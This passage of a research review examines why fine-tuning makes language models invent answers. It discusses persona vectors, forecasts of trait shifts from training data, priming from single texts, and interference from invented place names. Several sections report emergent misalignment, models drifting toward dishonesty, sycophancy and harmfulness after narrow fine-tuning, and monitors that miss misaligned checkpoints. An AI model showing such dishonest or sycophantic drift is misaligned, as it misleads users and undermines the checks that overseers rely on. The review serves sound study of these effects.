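If a model gives its default guess only on unfamiliar questions, something inside it must distinguish them from familiar ones. In *Fine-Tuned LLMs Know They Don't Know* (2025), Shi, Wang and colleagues looked for such a signal. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on HotpotQA, a question-answering dataset, which made the model much more likely to invent answers to unanswerable questions. They trained a simple classifier, or probe, on the original model's internal representations to tell answerable from unanswerable questions. The probe still worked well on the fine-tuned model without retraining.

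The fine-tuned model also regained much of its ability to decline questions after only 60 updates on examples that teach refusal. In a third test, Shi and colleagues picked out neurons that were important for refusing but not very important for the new task, reset them to their original values and made a small correction. On questions about made-up concepts, the gap between the refusal rates for unanswerable and answerable questions widened from 13.8 to 35.8 percentage points. Accuracy on HotpotQA fell only slightly, from 30.65 to 30.30 per cent.

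These results fit the default-guess account, in which fine-tuning changes how the model responds to unfamiliar questions but not its ability to tell them from familiar ones. The neuron-resetting result is better evidence for this than the probe result, because a probe can find information that the model doesn't use.

The test questions limit the conclusion, however, because Shi and colleagues trained the probe on questions with false premises, and a classifier might recognise some of these from their wording. A question about a real but obscure town offers no such clue. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) also says in its subtitle that internal states mainly reflect whether a model recalls knowledge, not whether its answer is true. A signal of recall would be enough to trigger a default guess when the model recalls nothing. But if the model recalls a falsehood, the question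 would look familiar, and relabelling the unfamiliar training examples with "I don't know" would do little to stop the wrong answer.

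## A general shift toward inventing answers

Shi and colleagues found that a fine-tuned model can keep its internal signal for unanswerable questions and still stop declining them. Something between the signal and the answer has probably changed, and the change could be a shift toward making things up that is the same on every question. In *Persona Vectors* (2025), Chen, Arditi and colleagues look for such a shift. They treat a character trait as a direction in the model's internal state, measure how far fine-tuning moves the model along it, and try to predict that movement from the training data. Their three traits are evil, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and hallucination.

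### Finding the direction

An activation is the list of numbers that one layer of the network computes for a token. The list has 3,584 entries in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and 4,096 in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the two models Chen and colleagues use. A direction is a fixed pattern across those entries.

To find the direction for a trait, Chen and colleagues start from a short description of it. For hallucination, the description is making up facts about unfamiliar topics instead of admitting ignorance. A language model uses the description to write questions likely to bring out the trait and five pairs of system prompts, the instructions that come before a conversation. One prompt in each pair instructs the model under study to invent answers, and the other instructs it to answer honestly. The model answers 20 questions under both kinds of prompt. A judge model scores every response from 0 to 100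 for hallucination, and Chen and colleagues drop the responses that didn't follow their prompt.

They average the activations over the tokens of each response, then over all the responses in each group, and subtract:

v = average activation of inventing responses − average activation of honest responses

Both groups answer the same questions, so most of the information about the subject in the activations cancels out. This gives one vector per layer. Chen and colleagues use the layer where adding the vector changes the model's behaviour most, which for hallucination is layer 16 in both models. *Persona Matters* (2026) uses a similar method for its own set of seven traits, but takes a layer about halfway through the network.

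The projection of an activation on the vector measures how far the activation lies in the vector's direction. In a made-up example where activations have only two entries, the average activation is (4, 5) for inventing responses and (1, 1) for honest ones. The difference is (3, 4), which has length 5, so dividing by 5 gives a direction of length one, (0.6, 0.8). An activation of (1, 2) then has a projection of 0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × 2 = 2.2.

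Adding the vector to the model's activations while it writes makes it invent more, and subtracting the vector makes it invent less. This test, called steering, shows that the direction affects behaviour. To check whether any vector of the same size would have the same effect, *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) compares real persona vectors with random directions and with vectors computed after shuffling the labels on the two groups of responses. Both controls had almost no effect on the trait, and the effect of the real vectors was 3 to 10 times as large.

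### Wrong answers in one field

Chen and colleagues built eight families of training data. Three each openly display one of the traits; the hallucination family, for example, contains made-up answers. The other five each cover a single kind of task: medical advice, programming, two collections of maths problems, and opinions. Every family has a normal version, one with subtle flaws and one with severe flaws. *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally* (2025), which reuses three of these fields, reports about 5,000 examples for code, 7,000 for medicine and 10,000 for maths.

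The hallucination score comes from questions about unfamiliar topics outside the training fields. Training on flawed answers in a single field changed the traits the models showed elsewhere, even though a mistaken step in a maths solution has little in common with a made-up answer about an unfamiliar subject. *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally* found a related effect in a newer model, Qwen3-32B, which became more dishonest on a separate test after training on the flawed code, maths or medical answers.

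To measure the movement, Chen and colleagues take the activation at the last token of each test question, before the model writes anything. They average these activations over the questions, subtract the starting model's average on the same questions, and project the difference on v. In the example above, if fine-tuning moves the average from (1, 2) to (2, 3.5), the projection rises from 2.2 to 4.0, a shift of 1.8. Raw shifts are hard to compare across models because activations differ hugely in scale. Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, found that the length of the average activation varied 80-fold among four models of similar size.

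Chen and colleagues found that, across the fine-tuned versions of a model, the shift along a trait's vector correlated with that trait's score at between 0.76 and 0.97, depending on the trait and the model. The shift along other traits' vectors correlated with the same score at between 0.34 and 0.86. A trait's own vector was the better predictor, but the two ranges overlap. A correlation of 0.86 accounts for 74 per cent of the variation in scores, so part of the shift must be common to several traits.

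Those experiments also mix two kinds of bad target: made-up answers about obscure subjects, which go beyond the model's knowledge, and wrong answers to easy medical questions, which contradict it. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) isolates the second kind. It trains models on four sets of wrong answers to the same questions, each set more wrong than the last, after measuring how strongly the starting model disbelieves each set. The more wrong the answers, the further the models drifted along persona vectors on 50 neutral questions, mostly toward dishonesty, overconfidence and machiavellianism. The trained models could still identify the true answer in multiple-choice form, yet their open answers to held-out questions were about as wrong as the training data. A test of open answers alone would therefore have wrongly suggested that the models had lost the true answers.

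### The forecast before training

Chen and colleagues also try to predict the shift from the training data and the starting weights. For every training question x they have the target response y, and they let the starting model write its own response y′. The projection difference for the example is

v · [a(x, y) − a(x, y′)]

where a is the activation averaged over the response and v has length one. Averaging over the dataset gives the forecast. If the target responses average (3, 4) in the two-entry example, their projection is 5.0. If the model's own responses average (2, 1), theirs is 2.0, and the difference is 3.0. This doesn't predict a shift of 3.0, only that the model will shift further than it would on a dataset with a difference of 1.0.

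Subtracting the model's own responses matters for the same reason that the residual matters in the one-step formula. A dataset of confident answers has a high projection, but training on it should change the model little if the model would have answered just as confidently anyway.

As predicted, datasets with a larger difference produced larger shifts and higher trait scores. The prediction also held for real chat datasets, where Chen and colleagues trained on the examples with the highest difference. These raised the trait more than randomly chosen examples did, even after a judge model had removed the ones that openly displayed it. For hallucination, the high-difference examples included responses to requests too vague to answer, where the assistant had filled in the missing details itself.

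Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, independently tested the forecast on the same two models, for evil and sycophancy but not hallucination. They mixed flawed and sound examples in equal parts, ranked them by projection difference, removed the highest-ranked and trained again. The ranking worked well when the training field was close to the test questions, as with medical advice and opinions. It was less reliable than gradient-based scores on flawed maths, the set furthest from the test questions, where a forecast is most needed. However, it was faster, taking 142 seconds to score 1,000 examples, compared with 1,161 for a standard gradient-based method.

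The forecast probably works poorly for the unknown facts that concern Gekhman and colleagues. When asked where Benedict is, the starting model guesses short, confident place names, and the target answer is one too. Their projections on the hallucination direction are therefore likely to be similar and the difference near zero, although the residual is close to its maximum. The same example would give a large difference for a chat model that would have said it didn't know of a place called Benedict. If this is right, the projection difference measures how much more readily questions are answered in the data than by the model, and it would miss most of the effect of Gekhman's runs on a model that was already guessing. Nobody seems to have computed it on such data.

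### Can one direction connect every question?

Pairwise coupling and a shared direction look like rival explanations, but Kowal and colleagues give a derivation that turns the first into the second. Take one training step on question u, and watch the activation for another question o at some middle layer. To a first approximation it changes by

−η · M(o,u) · g(u)

g(u) is the gradient of the loss with respect to the activation for u, and M(o,u) is the coupling between the two questions, measured at the middle layer instead of at the logits. The projection on v therefore changes by −η · v · M(o,u) · g(u).

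Calculating M takes a lot of compute, so Kowal and colleagues replace it with the identity matrix. The change becomes −η · v · g(u), which no longer contains o. They then replace the slope with the difference between the activations of the target response and those of the model's own response, a relation they present as approximate. The result is the projection difference.

The forecast therefore applies the coupling formula as if every question were coupled equally to every other. This assumption is crude for any single pair of questions, but it may be tolerable for a whole dataset because, as with the default guess, many weak effects in the same direction add up. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) describes the extreme case, where fine-tuning acts like adding one constant vector to the activations on every input. If that vector lies along a persona direction the model already has, a small change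 lowers the loss on all the training examples together, and gradient descent finds that change before learning anything narrower.

Such a shift would affect some questions more than others, even though it is the same everywhere. A uniform push toward B and C on exam questions would likewise change answers mainly where the model had no strong preference. The first questions to switch from declining to inventing an answer would be those the model was least sure about declining, and someone could identify them before training. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) attempts something similar for harmful behaviour. It found that fine-tuning affects some questions much more than others, and it predicts each test question's score after fine-tuning from the starting model's activations on that question.

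A shared shift doesn't determine which false answer appears, though. If Greece and Italy gain equally as answers to the Milan question, Italy keeps its lead. Gekhman's model was already answering every question when training began, so a greater tendency to answer can't turn its right answers into wrong ones. A shared direction could make the model lose right answers only if it also weakened recall, and Chen's hallucination questions can't test for that because they ask about unfamiliar topics. They measure something closest to a default guess, and only its general form, answering instead of declining.

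*HACK* (2025) makes a similar distinction between wrong answers a model gives because it lacks the fact and wrong answers it gives even though it has the fact. The experimenters provoked the second kind by changing the prompt. Steering helped with the second kind but not the first.

### Evidence for and against a single direction

The best support for a shared direction comes from work on emergent misalignment, where fine-tuning on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, makes a model broadly harmful. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), removing the persona directions from the activations during fine-tuning prevented the broad harm, and injecting them induced it. Removing them from the weight gradients had no effect, so the harm depends on the activations shifting along these directions, which more than one change to the weights can cause.

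For hallucination, the comparable intervention worked much less well. Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, ran Chen's unmodified extraction procedure on the two original models and on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. Fine-tuning on data that displayed hallucination or sycophancy raised the trait from between 4 and 34 per cent to between 89 and 100. They then added the vector to the activations during the same fine-tuning, so that the weights would not need to learn the shift, and removed it for testing. At the strongest setting, the hallucination score was still 77 per cent for the smaller Qwen model, 95 for Llama and 70 for the larger Qwen, which suggests that models can also learn to invent answers by routes other than this direction.

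The same treatment had a far larger effect on harmful requests. On HarmBench, which tests whether a model complies with such requests, the attack success rate fell from 61 to 22 per cent for Llama, from 72 to 4 for the smaller Qwen and from 91 to 6 for the larger. The vector apparently contains a good deal of general willingness to comply with requests. That would follow naturally from how Chen and colleagues extract it, since a response that invents an answer accepts the question, while an honest one often declines it. Tang and colleagues ran each setting only once and give no confidence intervals, but the drops for the two Qwen models are too large for that to matter much.

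*FineSteer* (2026) gives another reason to doubt that hallucination has a single direction. Methods that compute a separate steering vector for each question reduced hallucination much more than methods that use one vector for all questions. The gap was smaller for resisting jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. The paper attributes this difference to hallucinations being more varied.

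How evenly a trait spreads also seems to depend on the trait. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, fine-tuned five models on unsafe or sycophantic answers in one field and counted how often the trait appeared in others. When they converted the rates in both fields to positions on the normal curve, the points for different models and training settings fell close to one straight line for each pair of fields. Sycophancy appeared about as often in new fields as in the trained one, as equal coupling predicts. Unsafe advice spread less, and by different amounts to different fields. For a model left out of the fit, the lines predicted sycophancy well (a median R² of 0.94) and unsafe advice less well (0.67). Using the lines requires measuring the trait's rate in the trained field after fine-tuning, so they can't replace a forecast made from the training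 data. The study did not test hallucination.

### Movement that any fine-tuning causes

A model can also move along these directions without becoming worse. Nghiem and colleagues tracked seven alignment-related directions, such as honesty and harmlessness, through fine-tuning on harmful and harmless data. A single axis accounted for 78.6 per cent of the movement. In Llama and Gemma, harmless maths training moved the model in nearly the same direction as harmful medical advice, but not as far. When they used a vector for evil, built with Chen's method, to detect misaligned models, it missed 8 of 217 dangerous checkpoints and wrongly flagged 64 of 251 safe ones.

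Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, measured how much of the movement has nothing to do with the trained trait. They fine-tuned three models, Qwen3.5-9B, its base version and Nvidia's Nemotron-3-Super-120B, on 50 examples of each of 24 traits, and recorded what happened to the other 23. Hallucination isn't on their list, and the nearest entry is certainty, or how confidently a model states things relative to the evidence. These are the rank correlations between several forecasts and the side effects they observed, where 1 would be a perfect ordering:

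| Forecast of the side effect on a trait | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| The same fine-tuning on the other two models | 0.71 |
| Average side effect of training the same model on other traits | 0.58 |
| A system prompt asking the same model for the trained trait | 0.58 |
| Predictions by Claude Opus 5.5, a larger model from Anthropic | about 0.35 |
| Fine-tuning the same model on data meant to show no trait | 0.34 |

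The method in the second row doesn't use the trait the model was trained on, yet it does as well as prompting for that trait. A forecast like the projection difference should outperform this method before anyone attributes a rise in hallucination to fabricated answers in the training data. Chen's correlations don't include that comparison.

Hunter and colleagues also found that Qwen3.5-9B drifted toward its own base model, whatever the trait. Across the 24 traits, the drift correlated at 0.88 with the gap between the two models. This suggests a more ordinary cause for some invented answers. Chat models learn to admit ignorance late in their development, and further fine-tuning of almost any kind may partly undo that training.

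The method of fine-tuning may matter as well. Chen and colleagues used LoRA. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* discusses a result by Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in which LoRA training on insecure code moved a 32-billion-parameter model along the persona direction but full fine-tuning on the same data did not. Nghiem and colleagues, however, found that with harmful data in smaller models, the two methods moved the activations in nearly the same direction, with a cosine of at least 0.91. Full fine-tuning did this within 10 steps, while LoRA took about 60. Gekhman's runs used full fine-tuning, so a shift of this kind would probably have been complete long before the late losses began.

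## New facts that surface in unrelated text

A general tendency to invent answers doesn't determine which wrong answer a model gives. To study what does, an experimenter can teach a model an unusual word in one context and check whether it becomes more likely in others. Sun, Aksitov and colleagues (2025) did this at Google DeepMind in *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it*, using 1,320 short texts. They used a separate training run for each text, so they can be fairly sure which text caused a change. Ghosh and colleagues needed annotators to guess where a borrowed phrase came from.

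Sun's experiment also nearly covers the case missing from Ren and Sutherland's curves, because all of its test prompts are outside the training set. However, it tracks a single word rather than a whole response.

### One keyword per text

Sun and colleagues call their dataset Outlandish. They chose 12 keywords: three colours (mauve, vermilion, purple), three places (Guatemala, Tajikistan, Canada), three jobs (nutritionist, electrician, teacher) and three foods (ramen, haggis, spaghetti). For each keyword they made 110 texts with the help of Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google language model. The keyword appears only in the last sentence, usually as its last word. The 110 texts belong to 11 categories of ten texts each, which run from plain facts to nonsense:

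| Category | What an example says |
|---|---|
| Short real facts | Most states require a degree to become a teacher |
| Boring story | The artist who made a grey sculpture is from Tajikistan |
| Exaggerated story from a friend | A strange book claims that ripe bananas are vermilion |
| Story with falsehoods | A compass needle settles in the direction of the nearest haggis |
| Random story | The words of a fantastical story in random order, ending in "vermilion" |

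The test prompts are unfinished sentences on the same theme as the keyword. For vermilion, they include "The color of polluted water is" and a similar one about sand. Sun and colleagues measure how much likelier the keyword becomes as the next word:

priming score = average over the test prompts of (keyword's probability after training ÷ its probability before training)

The memorization score is the same ratio computed for the keyword in its own text, so it measures whether the model learned that text.

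A ratio can be large even when both probabilities are small. Suppose training raises the probability of "vermilion" from 0.001 to 0.01 for sand and from 0.00001 to 0.001 for polluted water. The ratios are 10 and 100, so the priming score, which is their average, is 55, although the model would still output "vermilion" at most one time in a hundred. The average also depends mostly on the prompts where the keyword was least likely before training.

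Sun and colleagues inserted each text into ordinary training in two settings. When the model was training on Alpaca, a set of instructions with responses, the text replaced one of the eight examples in each of 20 consecutive batches. In continued pretraining on Wikipedia, the text appeared in 40 consecutive batches. The models were two sizes of PaLM 2, an instruction-tuned version called FLAN, Gemma-2b and Llama-7b. An earlier workshop version of the paper, *How New Data Pollutes LLM Knowledge and How to Dilute It* (Sun et al., 2024), lists the last model as Llama-2-7b. Ten combinations of model and setting used all 1,320 texts, with a separate training run for each text. Many follow-up experiments used only the first four keywords, or 440 texts.

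### The forecast

Before training, Sun and colleagues measured eight properties of each text, including its length, its readability, the model's overall loss on it, and the probability the model gave the keyword where it appeared. They then correlated each measurement with the logarithm of the priming score. The keyword's probability had the most robust correlation, and rank correlations showed much the same pattern. The less likely the keyword was in its own text, the more it spread to other prompts.

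Priming appeared when the keyword's probability before training was below about one in a thousand, and there was very little above that. Sun and colleagues found the same threshold across different keywords, both sizes of PaLM 2, Gemma, and Llama.

This threshold is stricter than Gekhman's rule, which can class a fact as unknown even when the model assigns its answer a probability of 10 per cent. Sun's results suggest that such a fact would spread little, so some of the unknown facts in Gekhman's training sets may have done much more damage than others.

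In one experiment on the smaller PaLM 2, the text appeared in one batch out of every 20, or one in 160 training examples. The link between the keyword's probability and priming was robust after just three presentations. It also held when the text appeared in one batch out of 50.

These results come from teaching one fact at a time. Sun and colleagues also taught two texts with different themes together, and each primed its keyword about as much as it did alone. This doesn't show what happens when many new facts have conflicting answers of the same kind, as in Gekhman's runs, because two new colours would compete for the same prompts, whereas a colour and a job mostly would not.

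Putting the text in the prompt instead of training on it gave a much weaker link between the keyword's probability and priming, though some of it remained for keywords such as "electrician". Most of the effect therefore seems to depend on changing the weights. *Learning and Unlearning of Fabricated Knowledge in Language Models*, an earlier paper that also used Outlandish, found that models remember injected facts for tens of thousands of further training steps when those facts conflict with common knowledge. This doesn't show that priming lasts as long, since a model could keep the fact after the priming had faded.

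### What the keyword's probability measures

The keyword's probability in its own text determines the residual, but the residual is only 11 per cent larger for a keyword with probability 0.00001 than for one with probability 0.1, so a single step can't explain the forecast.

The difference builds up over several steps. A likely keyword loses most of its residual as soon as the model learns it, while an unlikely one has to gain much more before its residual shrinks. Suppose training continues until the keyword has a probability of 0.9 in its own text. In another prompt, the keyword's logit rises by a fixed share of its rise in the text. The formula sets this share as the coupling between the two prompts divided by the text's coupling with itself. If the share is 0.3 and the keyword remains unlikely in the other prompt, the numbers are these:

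| Keyword's probability before training | Gain in logit needed to reach 0.9 | Factor by which the keyword becomes likelier in the other prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4.4 | 3.7 |
| 0.001 | 9.1 | 15 |
| 0.00001 | 13.7 | 61 |

This calculation reproduces the direction of Sun's result, but it gives a gradual slope instead of a threshold at one in a thousand. A factor of 3.7 may look like almost no priming on a chart that also shows factors of 60, or the real effect may be sharper than this simple calculation predicts. The calculation also fits the finding that the overall loss on the text was a less reliable predictor of priming. That loss includes residuals for words like "hurricane" and "lullaby", and learning those words does little to directly raise the probability of "vermilion".

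Sun and colleagues suggest a similar explanation, since raising a keyword's probability from 0.00001 to nearly 1 requires a larger change than raising it from 0.1. If this were the whole explanation, texts that the model memorized more should also prime more. They tested this by tracking memorization and priming over the first five training steps. The two rose together in PaLM 2 but not in Gemma or Llama. FLAN also differed significantly from PaLM 2, although they share an architecture, so the difference must come at least partly from earlier training.

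In terms of the formula, PaLM 2 behaves as if the share that carries over were similar for every text. In the other models, the share could vary so much between texts that the amount memorized poorly predicts the amount of priming. But the keyword's probability still predicted priming in those models, which the table alone can't explain. Sun and colleagues say they don't yet understand the mechanism.

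One possible reason is that the way Sun and colleagues built the texts links the keyword's probability to coupling. The exaggerated stories end in claims such as "the primary color of a ripe banana is vermilion", which has nearly the same form as the test prompts about sand and water. The short fact about teachers ends in "to become a teacher", which looks less like a test prompt about jobs. If the strangest claims tend to resemble the test prompts most closely, part of the correlation may come from that resemblance. Comparing texts with the same last sentence but different keyword probabilities would test whether it does.

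### Which facts spread, and where

For a given keyword, Sun and colleagues test all 110 texts on the same prompts and average the results across those prompts. Even a perfect forecast of the priming score would therefore only rank the training texts. It would predict that one text about vermilion causes more priming than another, but not whether the word will turn up in answers about sand, water or skin.

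Similarly, a very low probability of "Greece" for Bergadena doesn't predict whether Milan or Madrid will be pushed more. That depends on the coupling, or on the overlap that experimenters use in its place.

Sun and colleagues found that priming was much weaker, but still present, when the test prompts had a different theme from the keyword, such as countries or jobs for a colour word. This suggests that prompts about colours are more strongly coupled to each other than to prompts about jobs. However, they seem to have measured priming by sampling text and counting how often the keyword appeared, and a colour word such as "vermilion" is much less likely to follow a prompt about jobs even before training. If training multiplied its probability by the same factor in both cases, it would still appear less often after the prompt about jobs. Comparing this factor for the two kinds of prompt would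 separate these explanations.

The similarity between two prompts may also depend more on their wording than their theme. Dang and colleagues found that the damage from unknown facts spread mostly to questions that shared the words of the trained question, even when the meaning differed. Sun's prompts share both theme and wording with many of the texts, so the experiment can't show which matters.

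### Rewording the text

If a low keyword probability causes priming, raising it before training should reduce priming. Sun and colleagues tested this with a method they call stepping stones. For each keyword, they took the four texts that caused the most priming and had Gemini rewrite them, keeping the facts but adding an explanation and a closely related word before the keyword. The rewritten banana text, for example, says that a ripe banana is a bright red-orange colour before calling it vermilion, which makes "vermilion" less surprising.

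The rewritten texts made the keyword much more probable before training, and the model still learned the original text. The priming score fell by a median of 75 per cent in PaLM 2 and about 50 per cent in Gemma and Llama. The main text reports 48 rewritten texts, but an appendix lists this experiment among those run on only four keywords, which would make 16.

Sun and colleagues chose the texts that had primed most, so some of the fall in priming could come from replacing extreme cases with more ordinary ones. Two other kinds of rewriting reduced priming less than the stepping stones did, which helps to rule this out as the main explanation. One rephrased the text and shuffled its sentences, and the other wrote out the consequences that would follow if the text were true.

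The experiment is still the best evidence that the residual matters, because it changes the keyword's probability instead of only observing it. But the rewriting also changes the words just before the keyword from "banana is" to "more accurately described as", which is less similar to "The color of polluted water is" and so could weaken the coupling too.

The rewriting may also move some of the priming to a different word. Suppose "vermilion" has a probability of 0.00001 in the original text. In the new version, "red-orange" has a probability of 0.001, and "vermilion" has a probability of 0.1 once "red-orange" has appeared. By the table above, the two words need gains of 9.1 and 4.4 logits. The total of 13.5 is close to the 13.7 that "vermilion" needed in the original, but the surprise is now split between two words. "Vermilion" therefore spreads much less, but the model might start calling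 sand red-orange. The priming score would not detect this because it tracks only the keyword. Sun and colleagues mention extending the score to synonyms and related terms as future work.

### Resetting the weights that changed most

The other remedy changes the trained weights instead of the text. After 20 training steps, Sun and colleagues took the 8 per cent of weights that had changed most and restored them to their values before those steps. They found the method by accident while testing how much of an update a model needs. Keeping only the largest 15 per cent of changes preserved both memorization and priming, but keeping only the next 15 per cent reduced priming.

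These were the median falls in the priming score for both remedies:

| Model | Stepping stones | Resetting the largest 8% of changes |
|---|---|---|
| PaLM 2 | 75% | 96% |
| Gemma-2b | about 50% | about 70% |
| Llama-7b | about 50% | about 50% |

Memorization stayed largely intact in all three models, and PaLM 2 was no worse at predicting the next word in Wikipedia articles. Resetting only 4 per cent of the changes reduced priming slightly.

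In the formula, coupling is a sum over all the weights. Each weight contributes the product of its gradient for the training text and its gradient for the other prompt. The pruning result suggests that a small share of the weights accounts for most of the coupling, while many different sets of weights are enough for the model to recall the text. If that is right, priming is an avoidable side effect of learning a new fact.

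Part of the result could have a simpler cause. After 20 presentations, the keyword's probability in its own text is probably close to one, so a smaller update would hardly change the memorization score. It could still change the priming score a lot while the keyword is rare in other prompts. For example, if the keyword starts at a probability of 0.00001 in its own text and training raises its logit by 18, its probability rises above 0.99. If every weight change is 22 per cent smaller, the logit rises by 14 and the probability still reaches 0.92. In another prompt, with a carry-over of 0.3 as before, the keyword becomes 67 times likelier instead of 221 times, a 70 per cent smaller increase.

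Making the whole update smaller could therefore produce falls in priming like those in Gemma and Llama, without targeting particular weights. The 96 per cent fall in PaLM 2 is harder to explain this way. If its carry-over were the same, shrinking all the changes equally by enough to cause that fall would cut the keyword's probability in the text that taught it to about 0.01. PaLM 2 may have a larger carry-over, however, since it was the model in which priming and memorization rose together. Sun and colleagues compared several slices and amounts of pruning, but shrinking all the changes equally would be a better control.

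### Does a likelier word amount to a fabricated answer?

A priming score of 100 can mean that a word's probability rose from one in a million to one in ten thousand, which hardly anyone would notice. Sun and colleagues therefore had PaLM 2 write the next ten tokens after each test prompt, sampling at its ordinary probabilities, and counted how often the keyword appeared. It appeared more often when its probability had risen, so priming does affect the text the model writes.

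But a keyword can appear in a correct answer. For polluted water, the model gave a sensible answer and then added the trained word: "often a muddy brown, but it can also be vermilion". Several test prompts also have no single right answer. Sand, for example, can be many colours, so one can't always mark the continuation as wrong.

In the stronger cases, the keyword replaced an answer that the model had been confident about. For example, the model most often called sand grey before training and then called it vermilion. This would count as both a lost answer and a reused one. Sun and colleagues give examples but don't report how often the model's most likely answer changed. There is therefore good evidence that a model reuses words from a single text, but weaker evidence about how many correct answers it loses as a result. The evidence provides little information about default guesses, which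 depend on the mix of answers to many unfamiliar training questions.

Later studies grade the answers that models write. Dang and colleagues, who cite Sun's finding, scored answers by exact match and found that the model got more questions wrong after learning new facts, but this method doesn't show whether a wrong answer came from the training set. Kaplan and colleagues found that accuracy on held-out questions stayed stable when they left the unknown facts out of training. This fits the idea that large residuals cause the damage, but it doesn't test the forecast for individual facts.

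Atmakuru and Goyal (2026), in *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training*, studied false statements that a model writes itself. They trained six open models with reinforcement learning on trivia and reading-comprehension questions. The reward depended only on the final answer, so training also reinforced any false statement in the reasoning that led to a correct one. They turned each false statement into a four-option multiple-choice question that included the false claim. After training, the models picked the false claim more often, by 4.83 percentage points on average. The rise was only 0.17 points for false statements from questions that the models had not trained on. On the trivia questions, it made almost no difference whether the model had later retracted the statement in the same reasoning.

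Atmakuru and Goyal warn that a model that chooses a false claim from a list wouldn't necessarily write it unprompted. They also tracked the log-probability of the false statements, which rose sharply after the training step that reinforced them. Both measures test the model on the same fact it trained on, so they are closer to Sun's memorization score than to the priming score. The model had written the statements itself, so many probably didn't have very low probabilities before training. A model can evidently memorize such statements, but Sun's threshold concerns whether a fact spreads to other prompts, which this study doesn't measure.

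With a small change, Sun's design could test the forecast on real mistakes. The test prompts would have to be questions with one correct answer that the model gives reliably before training. After each of the 1,320 runs, the experimenter would record the model's most likely answer to each question and count how often the keyword had replaced the correct one. The experimenter could then compare the count for each text with the keyword's probability before training, and the count for each question with its coupling to the text.

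## Invented place names and the forgetting of real ones

Sun and colleagues taught a model one or two new facts per run, while Kaplan and colleagues taught models up to a million invented towns and counted how many familiar facts the models then got wrong. They also measured how similar the invented names were to real ones in the model before training. Models got the most familiar facts wrong after learning the sets of names most similar to real ones.

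### The size of the loss

Kaplan's team first repeated Gekhman and colleagues' experiment on open models, using only the highest and lowest categories of the SliCK scale. They fine-tuned the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 on 8,000 HighlyKnown questions and 8,000 Unknown ones, then tested it on other HighlyKnown questions. All the questions came from four relations: the country a place is in, the capital of a country, and the language and country of origin of a creative work.

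Accuracy on the held-out questions fell from an early peak of 93 per cent to 78 per cent as the model learned 95 per cent of the unknown facts. It then levelled off. When the training set contained only the known facts, accuracy stayed at about 96 per cent. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B ended at 85 to 86 per cent with the unknown facts and 95 to 97 per cent without them.

### Habit, capacity or overlap

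Kaplan and colleagues test three explanations. The habit explanation is that training on unknown facts teaches the model to answer whether or not it knows the answer, so any set of unknown facts should do about the same damage, whatever the names look like. The capacity explanation is that new facts take up limited storage and push out old ones, so the damage should spread over all kinds of facts and grow with the number of new ones. The overlap explanation is that learning a new fact disturbs old facts whose subjects the model represents similarly, so the damage should depend on how similar the new subjects are to the old.

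Habit was never a strong candidate for lost answers, because the model already answered every held-out question before training began.

To separate the explanations, Kaplan's team invented places and taught the model which country each was in. They built one set of names, including Bergadena, by joining the first token of one real place name to the last token of another, sometimes with a middle token from a third. They threw out any name that matched a real place. The other set was random identifiers such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". They used the same question for both sets, "Which country is X located in?", and spread the countries about evenly over the names.

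The number of new places ranged from 1,000 to 1,000,000. In every run the model learned all of them and still answered at least 90 per cent of the known training questions correctly. Random identifiers lowered accuracy on the held-out questions by 0 to 4 points at every size, but city-like names lowered it by several points even in the smaller runs. The loss from city-like names grew steeply with the number of places.

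At a million facts, they also varied the answers, using real countries, invented country names or random country labels. These are the losses in percentage points:

| Names of the places | Real countries | Invented country names | Random country labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| City-like | 38 | 38 | 41 |
| Random identifiers | 4 | 4 | 4 |

City-like names cost 39 points on average, about ten times as much as identifiers, and the kind of answer made almost no difference.

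A shortage of capacity can't easily explain this gap, because a million identifiers need as much storage as a million city-like names. A shortage would also be surprising in a model with 1.5 billion weights. Picking one of about 200 equally common countries takes 7.6 bits, so a million answers take less than 8 million bits.

### Names with graded resemblance

To test whether the damage rises steadily with similarity, which takes more than two kinds of name, Kaplan and colleagues made two intermediate kinds. They replaced one or two tokens of each city-like name with tokens from the identifiers, and trained on 10,000 facts of each kind. To measure overlap with real cities, they gave the model 5,000 names of each kind before any fine-tuning. They took its last-layer representation at the last token of each name and averaged the cosine similarity with its representations of real cities.

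They also trained a simple classifier on the starting model's representations to tell real cities from things that are not places. On average, it gave real cities a 0.91 probability of being a city.

| Names of the places | Cosine with real cities | Probability of being a city | Loss on held-out questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random identifiers | 0.45 | 0.29 | 2.1 points |
| City-like, two tokens replaced | 0.58 | 0.50 | 3.8 points |
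| City-like, one token replaced | 0.64 | 0.62 | 7.2 points |
| City-like | 0.71 | 0.71 | 10.3 points |

The loss rises with the cosine across all four kinds of name. Four kinds would fall into the expected order by chance one time in 24, but the earlier experiment had already settled the order of the top and bottom rows. The new evidence is that the two intermediate kinds fell between them in the expected order. In two smaller samples of names, the cosines kept the same order at every layer, but the classifier's order held in only one sample.

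The cosines here rank training sets. All four runs used the same held-out questions, so a developer could use the cosines to learn that a list of city-like names is riskier than a list of identifiers, but not whether Milan is at more risk than Madrid.

### The associative-memory account

The explanation that Kaplan and colleagues give for this order does make a forecast for each old fact. They treat the model's store of facts as an associative memory, a table W that turns a subject into an answer. Each subject x has a direction k_x in the model's internal space and each possible answer y has a direction u_y. The score, or logit, of answer y for subject x is

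s_y(x) = u_y · W k_x

In the simplest memory of this kind, W is the sum of u_a k_xᵀ over all stored facts, where a is the right answer for x. Looking up Milan then retrieves the answer stored under Milan, plus a little of every answer stored under a similar direction.

A training step on new fact j, with subject direction k_j and target answer a_j, changes the table by

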